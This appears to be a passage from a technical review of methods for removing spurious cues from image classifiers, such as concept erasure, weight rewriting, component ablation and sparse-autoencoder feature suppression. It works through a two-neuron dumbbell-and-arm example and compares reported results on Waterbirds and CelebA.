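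In the two-neuron example, (0.8, −0.6) would measure the arm and (1, 0) would remove it. If dumbbells are equally common with and without arms, LEACE does exactly this and preserves all the dumbbell evidence. If they aren't, the difference of means includes part of the dumbbell direction, which makes the edit wrong. The illustrative scores below assume that half of all photographs show an arm. In the last two columns, 90% of photographs with an arm show a dumbbell, and 10% of those without one do.

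| Photograph | Original | LEACE, balanced | LEACE, 90% and 10% | LEACE within classes, 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell in a hand | 4.20 | 3.60 | 2.40 | 4.08 |
| Dumbbell on the floor | 3.00 | 3.60 | 4.80 | 4.08 |
| Arm alone | 1.20 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.12 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 0.12 |

With the unbalanced photographs, LEACE makes the average scores equal as intended, at 2.1 both with and without an arm. But among dumbbells, an arm now lowers the score by 2.4, twice as much as it used to raise it, so the classifier still relies on the arm but with the opposite sign.

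He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this kind of conflict is unavoidable. If a cue correlates with a class, an edit that makes the cue linearly undetectable over all photographs must either destroy the linear evidence for the class or leave the cue linearly detectable within at least one class. Suppose a score rises by 3 for a dumbbell and ignores arms, and dumbbells appear in 90% of photographs with arms but only 10% of those without. Photographs with arms would then score (0.9 − 0.1) × 3 = 2.4 more on average. LEACE forces the two averages to be equal, so the score has to offset that difference.

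He and colleagues therefore propose making the means equal within each class. In the last column of the table, this removes the arm's effect and keeps the dumbbell evidence. Fitting the edit requires photographs of every combination of class and cue, but applying it requires no labels.

The goal was to let hospitals share activations from chest X-rays without revealing which patients had a chest tube. Doctors use these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, which appeared in 88% of the X-rays with a tube and 11% of those without. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The version that works within classes recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost with LEACE.

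Even when the means are equal, a later layer can use the cue, because later layers aren't linear. Suppose an activation is 0 in every photograph without an arm, 1 in half of the photographs with an arm, and −1 in the other half. Its mean is 0 in both cases, so a linear classifier can't detect the arm from it, but a later layer could by computing the absolute value. The means are also guaranteed to be equal only on the photographs used to fit the edit, so a small difference may remain on new ones.

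Further training can also bring back a classifier's reliance on the removed concept. In a text experiment, Belrose and colleagues used a classifier that predicted people's professions from a language model's activations for their short biographies. Removing gender from the activations reduced the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognized their profession from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier on the edited activations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158. The gap compares men and women within each profession, which LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover. Anyone who retrains a dumbbell classifier's last layer after such an edit should test its reliance on arms again.

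### Bias vectors in vision transformers

In *No Training Wheels*, Gupta, Sethi and Sethi (2025) borrow their method from work on language models, where researchers add or remove a direction in a model's activations to change its behaviour. At each layer of a vision transformer, they average the whole-image token over a common group and a rare group of the same class, such as landbirds on land and landbirds on water. They call the difference between the two averages a bias vector.

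They tried two ways of removing it. The first picks the layer whose vector works best on validation images and projects that one vector out of every token at every layer. The second uses a separate vector for each layer and token position. The table compares the results, using vectors from landbirds for Waterbirds, blond people for CelebA and men for UTKFace. UTKFace is a collection of faces in which the task is to recognize gender and the cue is age. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, followed by average accuracy:

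| Test set | No edit | One vector everywhere | Separate vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.5% / 89.4% | 76.5% / 94.1% | 84.0% / 92.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% / 94.9% | 64.8% / 94.2% | 62.2% / 93.5% |
| UTKFace | 74.3% / 84.5% | 79.7% / 88.2% | 51.0% / 74.4% |

The single vector improved worst-group accuracy on all three datasets with almost no loss of average accuracy. Separate vectors worked best on Waterbirds but badly hurt performance on UTKFace. One likely reason is that a bird is easy to separate from its background, while age and gender affect the same parts of a face. This favours starting with a single vector for dumbbells in hands.

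The edits need no training, but computing the vectors and choosing among them requires images labelled by both class and cue. On CelebA, accuracy after editing remains well below group DRO's 88.9%. The size of the CelebA gain is somewhat uncertain because the paper reports exactly the same unedited accuracies for CelebA and an unrelated text dataset, which looks like a copying error.

### Splitting CLIP embeddings into concepts

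CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its final activations, called its embedding, with the written class names, so editing the embedding directly affects the answer. SpLiCE (Bhalla et al., 2024) approximates each embedding as a sum of a few entries from a fixed dictionary of concepts, such as words. One can then delete an unwanted entry, such as "water", and sum the rest.

The disadvantage is that the dictionary may not cover everything in the embedding. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* that if the dictionary can't express the true concepts, some error remains whatever amount of each dictionary concept is used. Rebuilding the embedding can then lose evidence about the object even before a spurious cue is removed.

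Zhao and colleagues instead learn the concepts from the pictures:

1. Find the main directions in which a collection of embeddings varies, using singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA.
2. Rotate these directions together so that each picture has large values for a few of them and small values for the rest. This standard technique is called Varimax.
3. Compare each rotated direction with the embeddings of written descriptions, and use the closest matches to interpret it.
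4. Set the amounts of the spurious concepts to zero and rebuild the embeddings from the others.

For Waterbirds, they learned 50 concepts and wrote descriptions that combined different birds with different backgrounds. They treated a concept as spurious if its closest descriptions had the same background but different birds. The results for CLIP without any training on Waterbirds were:

| Embedding | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
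|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.8% | 38.1% |
| Rebuilt from all 50 concepts | 85.5% | 39.0% |
| Rebuilt without background concepts | 89.6% | 60.7% |

The paper describes the gain as 22.6%, meaning percentage points. The middle row is a useful control: rebuilding the embeddings accounts for only 0.9 points of the gain. The result is hard to compare with those of other methods because Zhao and colleagues list 4,795 Waterbirds images, which is the size of the training set, not the usual test set. CLIP had not been trained on those labels, but the training set has a different mix of birds and backgrounds from the test set.

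In the CelebA experiment, which treated glasses rather than gender as the cue for hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose only from 74.2% to 75.1%. Rebuilding the embeddings from all the concepts had already raised it to 74.9%, so removing the glasses concept added just 0.2 percentage points.

To use this method for dumbbells, one would look for a concept whose closest descriptions mention arms or hands with many different objects. CLIP might instead have a concept for people lifting weights, and deleting that concept would also remove evidence for the dumbbell.

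## Rewriting the weights that carry the cue

Most of the edits in the previous section change a network's activations each time it runs. One can instead change the weights of one layer so that the layer responds differently to the cue. Such an edit can remove the cue or make the layer treat it as something else, such as treating snow as road.

### A layer as a memory

The method comes from work on image generators, which are networks that produce pictures. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, treat a layer as a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. A key is the list of activations that enter the layer at one place in the image, and its value is the list that comes out. If W is the matrix of the layer's weights, the layer looks up a value by multiplication:

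value = W × key

In a model that generates pictures of churches, one key might represent a dome, and its value the shapes that make up the dome. In a classifier, a key might represent a forearm, and its value would pass that information to later layers. A convolutional layer, the usual kind in older image networks, applies the same weights across the whole image, so changing a key's value changes it wherever that key occurs, in every photograph.

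If all the keys were at right angles to one another, one could replace a value without affecting the others. A layer usually has far more keys than input activations, so the keys overlap. Bau and colleagues look for new weights W′ that give the chosen key k its new value and otherwise change the layer's outputs as little as possible. The solution is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

C is a matrix that records how strongly each pair of input activations tends to be high together across the stored keys. Λ is a list with one number for each output activation, chosen so that W′k equals the new value. The added part is called a rank-one matrix because all its rows are multiples of C⁻¹k. The edit uses C⁻¹k as weights to measure how much of the key an input contains, and adds Λ to the output in proportion.

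The two-neuron example from the previous section illustrates what C does. The arm key is (1, 0) and the dumbbell key is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the layer has identity weights, which pass activations on unchanged, and the edit should map the arm key to zero. C has ones on the diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere, so the two activations tend to be high together.

1. C⁻¹k is (1.5625, −0.9375).
2. The arm key's old value is (1, 0). To cancel it, Λ times 1.5625 must equal (−1, 0), so Λ is (−0.64, 0).
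3. Adding Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ to the identity matrix gives new weights with rows (0, 0.6) and (0, 1).

The arm key now produces (0, 0). The dumbbell key produces (0.48, 0.8), so the first coordinate of its output has moved by 0.12. If we ignored C by replacing it with the identity matrix, the rows would be (0, 0) and (0, 1). The dumbbell's first coordinate would then move by 0.6, to zero, as it does when we project out the arm direction.

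C makes this difference because C⁻¹k is proportional to (1, −0.6). When the second activation is high, the first is usually high as well, so the edit treats part of the first activation as coming from something other than an arm. The perfect arm detector in the previous section had weights proportional to (1, −0.75), and an edit using those weights wouldn't have changed the output for the dumbbell key.

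C protects the stored keys only on average. The key (0, 1) is unusual in this example because its two activations are not high together. The edit turns it into (0.6, 1), whereas an edit that ignored C would have left it unchanged. The unintended damage may therefore fall mainly on unusual images, so a test on ordinary photographs can miss it.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, analyse the extreme case, in which the new key points partly in a direction that no stored key covers. C contains no information about that direction, so the edit can disturb other associations. They argue that spurious cues largely avoid this problem, because the network met the cue in training and already computes suitable activations for photographs without it. The edit only has to redirect the cue to those activations. They report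 good results with as few as one cleaned-up photograph. (Strictly, C has no inverse unless the stored keys cover every direction, so in practice the question is how rare the key is.)

Real layers also apply nonlinear operations after the multiplication, so no formula gives Λ. Bau and colleagues keep C⁻¹k fixed and adjust Λ in small steps until the layer's output is close to the desired value.

They compared this edit with setting neurons to zero, using a generator of church pictures that sometimes added text resembling stock-photo watermarks. Among 1,000 pictures, 64 had a visible watermark in the middle and 26 had one at the bottom. Zeroing the 30 neurons most correlated with the text removed every watermark in the middle but left six at the bottom. Zeroing 60 neurons left four and began to distort the churches. The rank-one edit removed every watermark with few other changes, even though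 the team had cleaned its target picture by zeroing 30 neurons.

### Editing a classifier with one pair of images

Santurkar and colleagues adapted the method to classifiers. In one of their examples, they wanted CLIP to ignore the word "iPod" on a household object:

1. Prepare two versions of a photograph, such as a can opener with "iPod" typed on it and the same can opener with a white patch over the word. A mask marks the area that differs.
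2. Run the altered version, with the word, and record the activations that enter the chosen layer in the masked area. These are the keys.
3. Run the original version, here the one with the white patch, and record the activations that leave the same layer in the same area. These are the values.
4. Find the main direction of the keys, use it as k in the formula, and adjust Λ until the layer turns the keys into the values as nearly as possible.

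The edits don't use class labels, and each took a little over a minute. Santurkar and colleagues computed C from the keys of the whole test set.

They found that edits worked better without the mask, when the layer also had to reproduce its original outputs in the rest of the image. They suggest that this helps preserve the layer's other associations, and they ran both real-world tests this way. Dropping the rank-one restriction made the edits much less effective, probably because the weights could then overfit the few example images.

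The first real-world test used a VGG16 classifier that recognized vehicles less reliably on snow than on ordinary roads. Santurkar and colleagues took one photograph of a police van, replaced the road with a snow texture, and edited the last convolutional layer to treat snow as road. They tested the edited classifier on about 130 real photographs with snowy roads, drawn from seven other classes such as fire trucks and school buses. The edit reduced errors in several of these classes. Fine-tuning on the same synthetic picture, with its class label, did not help.

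The edit could have harmed classes that depend on snow, such as skis. On the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three images. This drop is small, but C came from the same test set, so the edit had partly protected these images.

In the second test, the team looked for false alarms by photographing six household objects, including a teapot and a mug, with a handwritten "iPod" label attached. A single edit, based on either the can opener or a photograph of the labelled teapot, corrected every error that the label caused. Fine-tuning only the edited layer corrected some of them. Fine-tuning the later layers as well corrected most, but the model then tended to classify pictures containing the word as "teapot", the class of the training picture, and became less accurate on ordinary pictures of iPods. The test was small, with six objects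 and one word, but the can opener wasn't one of the six, so the edit clearly carried over to other objects.

Santurkar and colleagues ran a larger test on repainted photographs, which they had also used to probe what classifiers rely on. For example, they gave wheels a wooden texture, then used three pairs of images from a single class to edit the classifier to treat wooden wheels as normal ones. They counted only photographs that the classifier had recognized before the repainting, and only settings that lowered overall accuracy by at most 0.25 percentage points.

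In the class that supplied the examples, both editing and fine-tuning corrected many errors. In other classes, editing often reduced errors by more than 20 percentage points, while fine-tuning usually caused more errors than it corrected. Fine-tuning on cars with wooden wheels, for instance, may teach the network to associate wooden wheels with cars, so that it misclassifies a scooter with wooden wheels. Editing changes how the layer represents a wooden wheel on any vehicle.

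Besides the example pairs, the method needed data for choosing the layer and other settings. Santurkar and colleagues chose these using 30% of the repainted test photographs, which included other classes. They left out cases in which the repainted concept overlapped the object, such as "dog" for the class "poodle". The results therefore provide little evidence about cues that cover the object.

Santurkar and colleagues point out that someone still has to choose which concept to edit and understand the consequences. Editing a classifier to treat snow as road would be a mistake if people can recognize some of its classes only by the snow. An attacker could also use the method to introduce a fault.

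Edits can weaken a classifier in ways that its ordinary test set doesn't reveal. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Edit at your own risk*, tested rewriting and several other methods on the snow task and on similar artificial tasks. Edited models nearly always lost accuracy on degraded ImageNet photographs, such as blurred ones, by an amount that depended on the method and the layer. One remedy is to mix the old and new weights:

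final weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × edited weights

A smaller α preserves more of the original behaviour but repairs less. Brown and colleagues balanced the two well by fine-tuning a single layer and then mixing the weights in this way. They also found that a simpler low-rank edit was effective, which suggests that part of the success of rewriting comes from restricting the change, regardless of the direction given by C⁻¹k.

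### Image pairs for the dumbbell

The following design applies the method to the dumbbell. It is a proposal, not a result.

For the false alarm, the altered image would show an arm with an empty hand, and the original would show the same scene without the arm. The mask would cover the arm. The layer would learn to produce background activations wherever it receives arm activations.

For the miss, the "altered" image would show a dumbbell on a stand, and the "original" would show the same dumbbell in the same position in someone's hand. The mask would cover only the weight plates. Activations at the plates also depend on what is nearby, so those from the held dumbbell may include extra evidence from the arm. The edit would supply this evidence for a dumbbell that no one is holding.

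The mask is essential for the second pair, even though Santurkar and colleagues got better results without one. An unmasked edit would also map the background beside the dumbbell to the activations of an arm, and similar backgrounds might then raise the dumbbell score in any photograph.

The table shows the effect on the example two-neuron classifier, whose dumbbell logit has weights (0.6, 0.8). The edit in the last column also maps the activations of a dumbbell without an arm, (1.8, 2.4), to those of one held by an arm, (3.8, 2.4).

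| Photograph | Original | Arm mapped to zero, C ignored | Arm mapped to zero, with C | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell in a hand | 4.20 | 1.92 | 2.78 | 4.20 |
| Dumbbell on the floor | 3.00 | 1.92 | 2.78 | 4.20 |
| Arm alone | 1.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Using C reduces the loss of dumbbell evidence from 36% to 7%, and the second pair more than offsets the remaining loss. The result is perfect only because a layer with two neurons has just two independent keys, and the edit specifies a value for each.

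In a real network, all 1,000 classes share the edited layer. The first pair would remove arms as evidence for "Band Aid" as well as for "dumbbell", whereas editing only the dumbbell logit would leave "Band Aid" unchanged. The second might raise the "dumbbell" score whenever a barbell's plates are visible, and might make later layers respond to a dumbbell on the floor as if an arm were beside it. The test photographs should therefore include barbells and bandaged arms, as well as dumbbells and arms that were not used in the edit.

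### Switching off components

Rewriting requires someone to name the cue and produce a picture with and without it. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, start instead from two sets of labelled photographs. The model should improve on the target set and stay the same on the reference set. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), estimates which parts of the model to switch off:

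1. Divide the model into components. For a ResNet-50, these are its 22,720 convolutional filters, each of which computes one kind of activation across the image.
2. Set a random 5% of the components to zero, run the model on a photograph, and record the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. Repeat this with many random selections. For the ResNet-50, the team used 100,000.
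3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from the list of components left on. Each component's coefficient estimates its contribution to the margin for that photograph.
4. Estimate the contributions for every photograph in both sets, and compute a t-statistic for each component:

t = (mean in target set − mean in reference set) / √(variance in target set / its size + variance in reference set / its size)

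5. Set the components with the most negative t to zero.

For the dumbbell, the target set could contain photographs of dumbbells on the floor and of arms without dumbbells. Suppose a filter contributes −0.3 to the margin on these photographs and +0.1 on the reference photographs. Switching it off should raise the margin on the target set by about 0.3 and lower it on the reference set by about 0.1.

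The contributions of different components add up only approximately. On new random selections, COAR's predictions for the ResNet-50 correlated at 0.65 with the actual margins. Estimates from switching off one filter at a time reached only 0.34, probably in part because other filters can make up for the missing one.

On Waterbirds, zeroing 210 filters raised worst-group accuracy from 64% to 83% without lowering average accuracy. On CelebA, zeroing 26 filters raised worst-group accuracy from 47% to 85% but lowered test accuracy by 5%. Both edits used just 20 labelled training examples from each group.

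COAR also worked when the cue was a mark on the picture. Shah and colleagues trained a small ResNet-18 on photographs in which half of the airplanes had a blue square. Adding the square to test photographs lowered accuracy from 89% to 37%, because the network misclassified many other objects as airplanes. The team used ten pairs of photographs, with and without the square, to identify 25 filters to switch off. Switching them off raised accuracy with the square to 84% and lowered accuracy without it by no more than one point.

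Zeroing 300 components (0.4%) of a vision-transformer version of CLIP made it more accurate on household objects with words written on them. The components were chosen using 15 pairs of images, with one image in each pair containing words added by computer. Average accuracy rose from 51% to 89% on new images with computer-added words, and from 54% to 86% on photographs of objects with physical labels. The test covered several words, including "taxi" and "twitter", so it is broader evidence than the test on six objects labelled "iPod".

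COAR's weakness is that a filter can serve several purposes. In one test, an ImageNet classifier had labelled a photograph of a ballpoint pen "keyboard", and Shah and colleagues corrected the error by switching off three filters. Average margins hardly changed, but the margins for some pictures of crosswords fell by more than five points. Shah and colleagues call these edits coarse and note that COAR requires many runs of the model. COAR also doesn't show what a filter detects, so one would still need to test whether an edit had reduced reliance on arms or changed something else.

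### Removing attention heads

In a vision transformer, the natural components are attention heads. Each layer has several heads, and each head determines which tokens to draw on and what information to copy from them. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) uses the fact that CLIP's final embedding is essentially a sum of contributions from its layers and heads. Most of the direct contribution comes from the heads in the last four layers, which total 64 in the ViT-L version of CLIP.

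CLIP compares images with text, so researchers can describe a head's contributions in words. The TextSpan algorithm starts with 3,498 sentences written by ChatGPT. It finds the sentence whose direction accounts for the most variation in a head's output across many images, removes that direction, and repeats. The best descriptions of one head include "Urban park greenery" and "Tranquil boating on a lake", so the team labelled it "locations". Other heads specialise in shapes, colours or the number of objects.

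For Waterbirds, Gandelsman and colleagues picked out the location heads by reading these descriptions. They replaced each head's direct contribution to the embedding with its average over a set of images, so that it no longer varied with the background. As a control, they did the same to ten random heads, five times over, and kept the best result. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| CLIP model | No edit | Best of five random edits | Location heads averaged |
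|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| ViT-L | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
| ViT-H | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

The gain for ViT-L is large, but the best random edit also gained ten points. Removing the location heads gained only six points in ViT-H, the largest of the three models. Background information may still reach that model's embedding through other heads, or through the effect of earlier heads on later layers, which this edit does not change. Gandelsman and colleagues also found that many heads have no single clear role.

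Removing a head can erase knowledge that is useful for other tasks. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) distinguishes parts of the model that represent the background itself from parts that link the background to a kind of bird. Most of the heads that TextSpan picks out appear to represent the background itself, so removing them would make CLIP worse at recognizing backgrounds. It would be better to remove only the link between the background and the bird.

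Other researchers have removed attention heads to stop CLIP from relying on words written in images. *Dyslexify* (2025) used probes to show that information about the words appears abruptly in the second half of CLIP's layers, and that attention layers add it to the whole-image token. The method switches off selected heads for that token only. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) scores sparse features in the last fifth of the network, then averages the scores for each head to separate heads that process words from heads that process the rest of the picture.

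### Smaller cuts within a head

A head can carry several kinds of information, so removing all of it may be unnecessary. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, divide each head into smaller parts with a method called SITH. They take the matrix W that determines what a head copies, and split it by singular value decomposition:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

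Each term reads one direction, u, from the activations and writes another, v, with strength σ. In ViT-L, r is 64. Setting one σ to zero subtracts a rank-one matrix from the weights, so this edit closely resembles the one by Bau and colleagues. But SITH can weaken or strengthen only the directions that the decomposition produces, while rewriting can target any key.

SITH describes each v as a combination of a few concepts from a dictionary. It uses only the model's weights, so it needs no images. Gandelsman and colleagues had labelled one head "geo-locations" because its descriptions included Arizona, Alberta and Rio de Janeiro. SITH found a direction within that head for ocean beaches and surf culture, so one could edit the head to remove beaches and keep deserts.

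For Waterbirds, a language model read the concepts and picked out the directions related to backgrounds, and the team set their strengths to zero. They compared this with zeroing whole heads in the same version of CLIP:

| Edit to ViT-L | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random singular values set to zero | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads set to zero | 81.8% | 68.0% |
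| Background singular values set to zero | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The random edits slightly lowered accuracy, so the gain comes from the choice of directions. The finer cuts raised worst-group accuracy by only 2.6 percentage points over removing whole heads. Gandelsman and colleagues reached 72.9% with whole heads by replacing them with averages instead of zeros. The two studies may differ in other ways, but the replacement value seems to matter at least as much here as the size of the cut.

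Removing parts of heads instead of whole heads would probably help more with arms than with backgrounds. Several heads specialise in locations, so removing them does little harm to a bird classifier. None of the example heads that Gandelsman and colleagues present specialises in arms. The closest is one they labelled "objects", whose top descriptions are legs, a jacket, a helmet, a scarf and a table. If that head also encoded arms, removing it would affect helmets and tables too. Zeroing a single direction within the head might avoid this, if the decomposition gives arms their own direction.

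## Switching off sparse features in vision transformers

Splitting an attention head's weights gives a fixed set of directions, which may not include one specific to arms. A sparse autoencoder learns its directions, called features, from the network's activations. It can learn many more features than the layer has neurons, so one of them is more likely to respond to arms and little else. Researchers can then switch off that feature and leave the rest of the layer unchanged.

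### Why one neuron may respond to several things

The usual explanation is superposition. A network has to represent far more things than a layer has neurons, so it represents each one as a direction that mixes several neurons, and these directions overlap. In the two-neuron example, arms have the direction (1, 0) and dumbbells have (0.6, 0.8), so the first neuron responds to both. The overlap does little harm if two things rarely appear together.

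Neurons like the earlier one that responds to cats, foxes and cars led Anthropic (2023) to conclude that single neurons are not a natural unit for people to study. Many researchers learned dictionaries of directions because of this view, though some now dispute the view.

### Training the dictionary

The autoencoder's encoder computes a coefficient for every entry in the dictionary, and its decoder rebuilds the activations a from those coefficients:

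zₖ = max(0, wₖ · a + bₖ)

rebuilt activations = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + constant

Each d is a direction of length 1, and each w is a list of weights that detects when its direction is present. Training leaves the classifier unchanged, needs no labels, and minimises

loss = (distance between a and the rebuilt activations)² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + …)

The second term pushes most coefficients to zero. Another common design, the top-k autoencoder, drops this term and keeps only the k largest coefficients.

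In the two-neuron example, a dumbbell on the floor has activations (1.8, 2.4). A dictionary containing the two neurons themselves would need coefficients of 1.8 and 2.4, which add up to 4.2. An entry for dumbbells needs only a coefficient of 3, which gives a smaller penalty. A dumbbell in a hand, (3.8, 2.4), is 2 units of arm plus 3 units of dumbbell. The encoder can measure the arm using the weights of the perfect arm detector, (1, −0.75), while the decoder keeps the arm's direction, (1, 0).

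But the same penalty can also merge the cue with the object. A single entry for "dumbbell in a hand", pointing along (3.8, 2.4), needs a coefficient of 4.49, while the separate entries need coefficients that total 2 + 3 = 5. If most dumbbells in the training images are in people's hands, the autoencoder can reduce the penalty by learning the merged entry.

### Selecting and switching off a feature

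The procedure has four steps:

1. Run photographs with and without the cue through the network and the encoder, and list the features that respond more strongly when the cue is there.
2. For each one, look at the photographs and image patches that activate it most.
3. Switch it off and measure how the class logit changes. As a control, do the same with random features that are about equally active.
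4. Keep the useful edits and test the classifier on new photographs from every combination of class and cue.

Switching off feature k subtracts its contribution:

new activations = a − zₖdₖ

This preserves whatever the dictionary didn't capture, which would be lost if the later layers received the rebuilt activations. It also changes nothing for a photograph in which the feature is inactive, so the encoder replaces the separate detector used in reactive P-ClArC. The table shows the illustrative dumbbell scores for a dictionary with separate entries and for one that also has the merged entry.

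| Photograph | Original | Separate entries, arm off | Merged entry present, arm off | Merged entry off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell in a hand | 4.20 | 3.00 | 4.20 | 0 |
| Dumbbell on the floor | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Arm alone | 1.20 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the arm and the dumbbell have separate entries, switching off the arm entry removes the arm's effect and keeps all the dumbbell evidence, whereas projecting out the arm direction lost 36% of it. When one entry merges the two, switching off the arm entry doesn't change the held dumbbell's score, and switching off the merged entry destroys that score.

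Marks and colleagues first showed the procedure, which they called SHIFT, on language models. They switched off gender-related features in a classifier meant to recognize people's professions.

### Suppressing cue features in CLIP

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 49,152 features for each of CLIP's 12 layers. They used activations from the residual stream, a running total of 768 numbers per token to which every layer adds its output.

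They switched off every feature in a layer that satisfied

mean activation with the cue > mean activation without the cue + τ

For each layer, they tried values of τ from 0.000001 to 1 and compared the results on validation images. In a strict version of the search, they looked for the best overall and worst-group accuracy together. In a relaxed version, they prioritized worst-group accuracy and let accuracy in other groups fall by up to 4%.

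The Waterbirds task was the usual one, but the CelebA task was reversed, so CLIP had to recognize gender, with blond hair as the spurious cue. The table gives the best result for each kind of edit. "Neurons" here are single activations of the residual stream.

| Test set | Edit | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | None | 92.8% | 77.8% |
| CelebA | Neurons, relaxed | 93.5% | 80.6% |
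| CelebA | Dictionary features, strict | 93.6% | 81.1% |
| CelebA | Dictionary features, relaxed | 94.7% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds | None | 68.8% | 22.4% |
| Waterbirds | Neurons, relaxed | 68.8% | 22.4% |
| Waterbirds | Dictionary features, strict | 69.0% | 24.6% |
| Waterbirds | Dictionary features, relaxed | 70.1% | 36.6% |

Switching off random features never raised the worst group above 78.9% on CelebA or 22.6% on Waterbirds, so the choice of features matters.

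Joseph and colleagues don't report results for the other groups separately, but their percentages allow a rough calculation. The percentages are consistent with a CelebA test set of 720 faces, including 180 in the worst group, and the standard 5,794 Waterbirds pictures, including 642 in the worst group. If those counts are right, the relaxed edit led CLIP to classify a net 16 more faces correctly in CelebA's worst group and two fewer across the other groups. On Waterbirds, it classified 91 more pictures correctly in the worst group and 18 fewer across the others. The edit therefore did little harm to the other groups in total, but CLIP still misclassified almost two thirds of Waterbirds' worst group. The gains are also probably a little inflated, because each is the best of dozens of combinations of layer and dictionary.

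Like the difference of means, the selection rule can mix up the cue and the class when the two are correlated. Suppose dumbbells again appear in 90% of photographs with an arm and 10% of those without. In the photographs with an arm, the arm feature averages 2.0 higher, but the dumbbell feature averages 2.4 higher. With τ at 2.2, the rule would switch off the dumbbell feature and keep the arm feature. Something similar may have happened with CelebA, since 94% of the blond people in its full training set are women. Matched pairs would help with this problem too.

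The same team did use matched pairs to stop CLIP from relying on written words. They compared ordinary ImageNet pictures with copies that had words added, and used the comparison to choose 495 features to switch off, including some chosen only because their directions were similar to the others'. On three datasets of pictures with misleading words, accuracy rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67%, and from 54% to 79%. ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points.

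Inspecting every active feature by hand would be difficult in CLIP. In the first layer, an image patch typically activated 300 to 700 features, compared with 20 to 50 for a word or word fragment in GPT-2, an early language model. Most features also have little effect on their own. When the team amplified 12,000 features from the last layer one at a time, only 1,322 clearly changed CLIP's output.

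### Tracing a class back to its cue

One can narrow the search by starting from the class and working backwards. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trains a dictionary for every layer and estimates how much an earlier feature affects a class through a later one:

effect = (earlier feature's activation − its median) × (change in the later feature per unit of the earlier one) × (change in the class score per unit of the later one)

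The class score here is the logit minus the average logit of all classes. For example, suppose a graffiti feature has an activation of 3.0 and a median activation of 0.5. If each unit of graffiti activation raises a "freight car" feature by 0.4, and each unit of that feature raises the class score by 1.2, the graffiti feature's effect on the score is (3.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 × 1.2 = 1.2. The rates come from derivatives, which avoids rerunning the network for each feature.

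The method keeps the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the previous layer that most affect them, and so on. The result is a small graph called a circuit. For one picture of a freight car, the "freight car" feature near the end of the network depended on features for graffiti, containers and wheels.

The study did this for one picture in each of seven ImageNet classes with known spurious cues, and switched off one feature per class. The mAUC, which measures how well the network ranks pictures of the object above pictures of only the cue, rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.8%. SpuFix, which analyses all the training photographs of a class, reached an mAUC of 0.917 with the same accuracy. Switching off seven features achieved about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement in mAUC.

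This is the clearest sign that a single feature can account for much of a cue's influence, but the classes were chosen because their cues were already known. The accuracy figure is also a weak check for unintended harm. A loss of 0.1 percentage points is about 50 ImageNet validation images, and the seven classes have only 350 in total, so they could have lost much more accuracy than the average.

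For a dumbbell classifier, one would trace the circuit for a held dumbbell and look for an arm feature that feeds the dumbbell feature. If the circuit contains only a merged feature for "dumbbell in a hand", one should look in an earlier layer.

### Reading connections from a transcoder

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one point in a network, whereas a transcoder approximates a step of the computation. Each layer of a vision transformer has attention heads and an MLP block, a small network of neurons that processes each token separately and adds its output to the residual stream. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, train cross-layer transcoders on these MLP blocks. A cross-layer transcoder turns each block's input into sparse features, then uses them to predict the output of that block and every later one.

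Each feature reads from one fixed direction and writes to fixed directions in later layers. The strength of the connection from feature s to a later feature t therefore follows from the weights alone:

connection weight = (sum of the directions that s writes to the layers in between) · (direction that t reads)

To look for spurious cues, Chen and colleagues take the feature with the most influence on a class's logit. They then compare each earlier feature's connection weight with how often both features are active in pictures of the class:

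| Connection weight | Active together | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Rarely | Spurious cue |
| High | Often | Real evidence for the class |
| Low | Often | Common in these pictures, but the network doesn't use it |

In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, this method picked out graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", two spurious correlations that Neuhaus and colleagues had already found. These examples are encouraging, but they don't show how often the method wrongly flags a feature as spurious.

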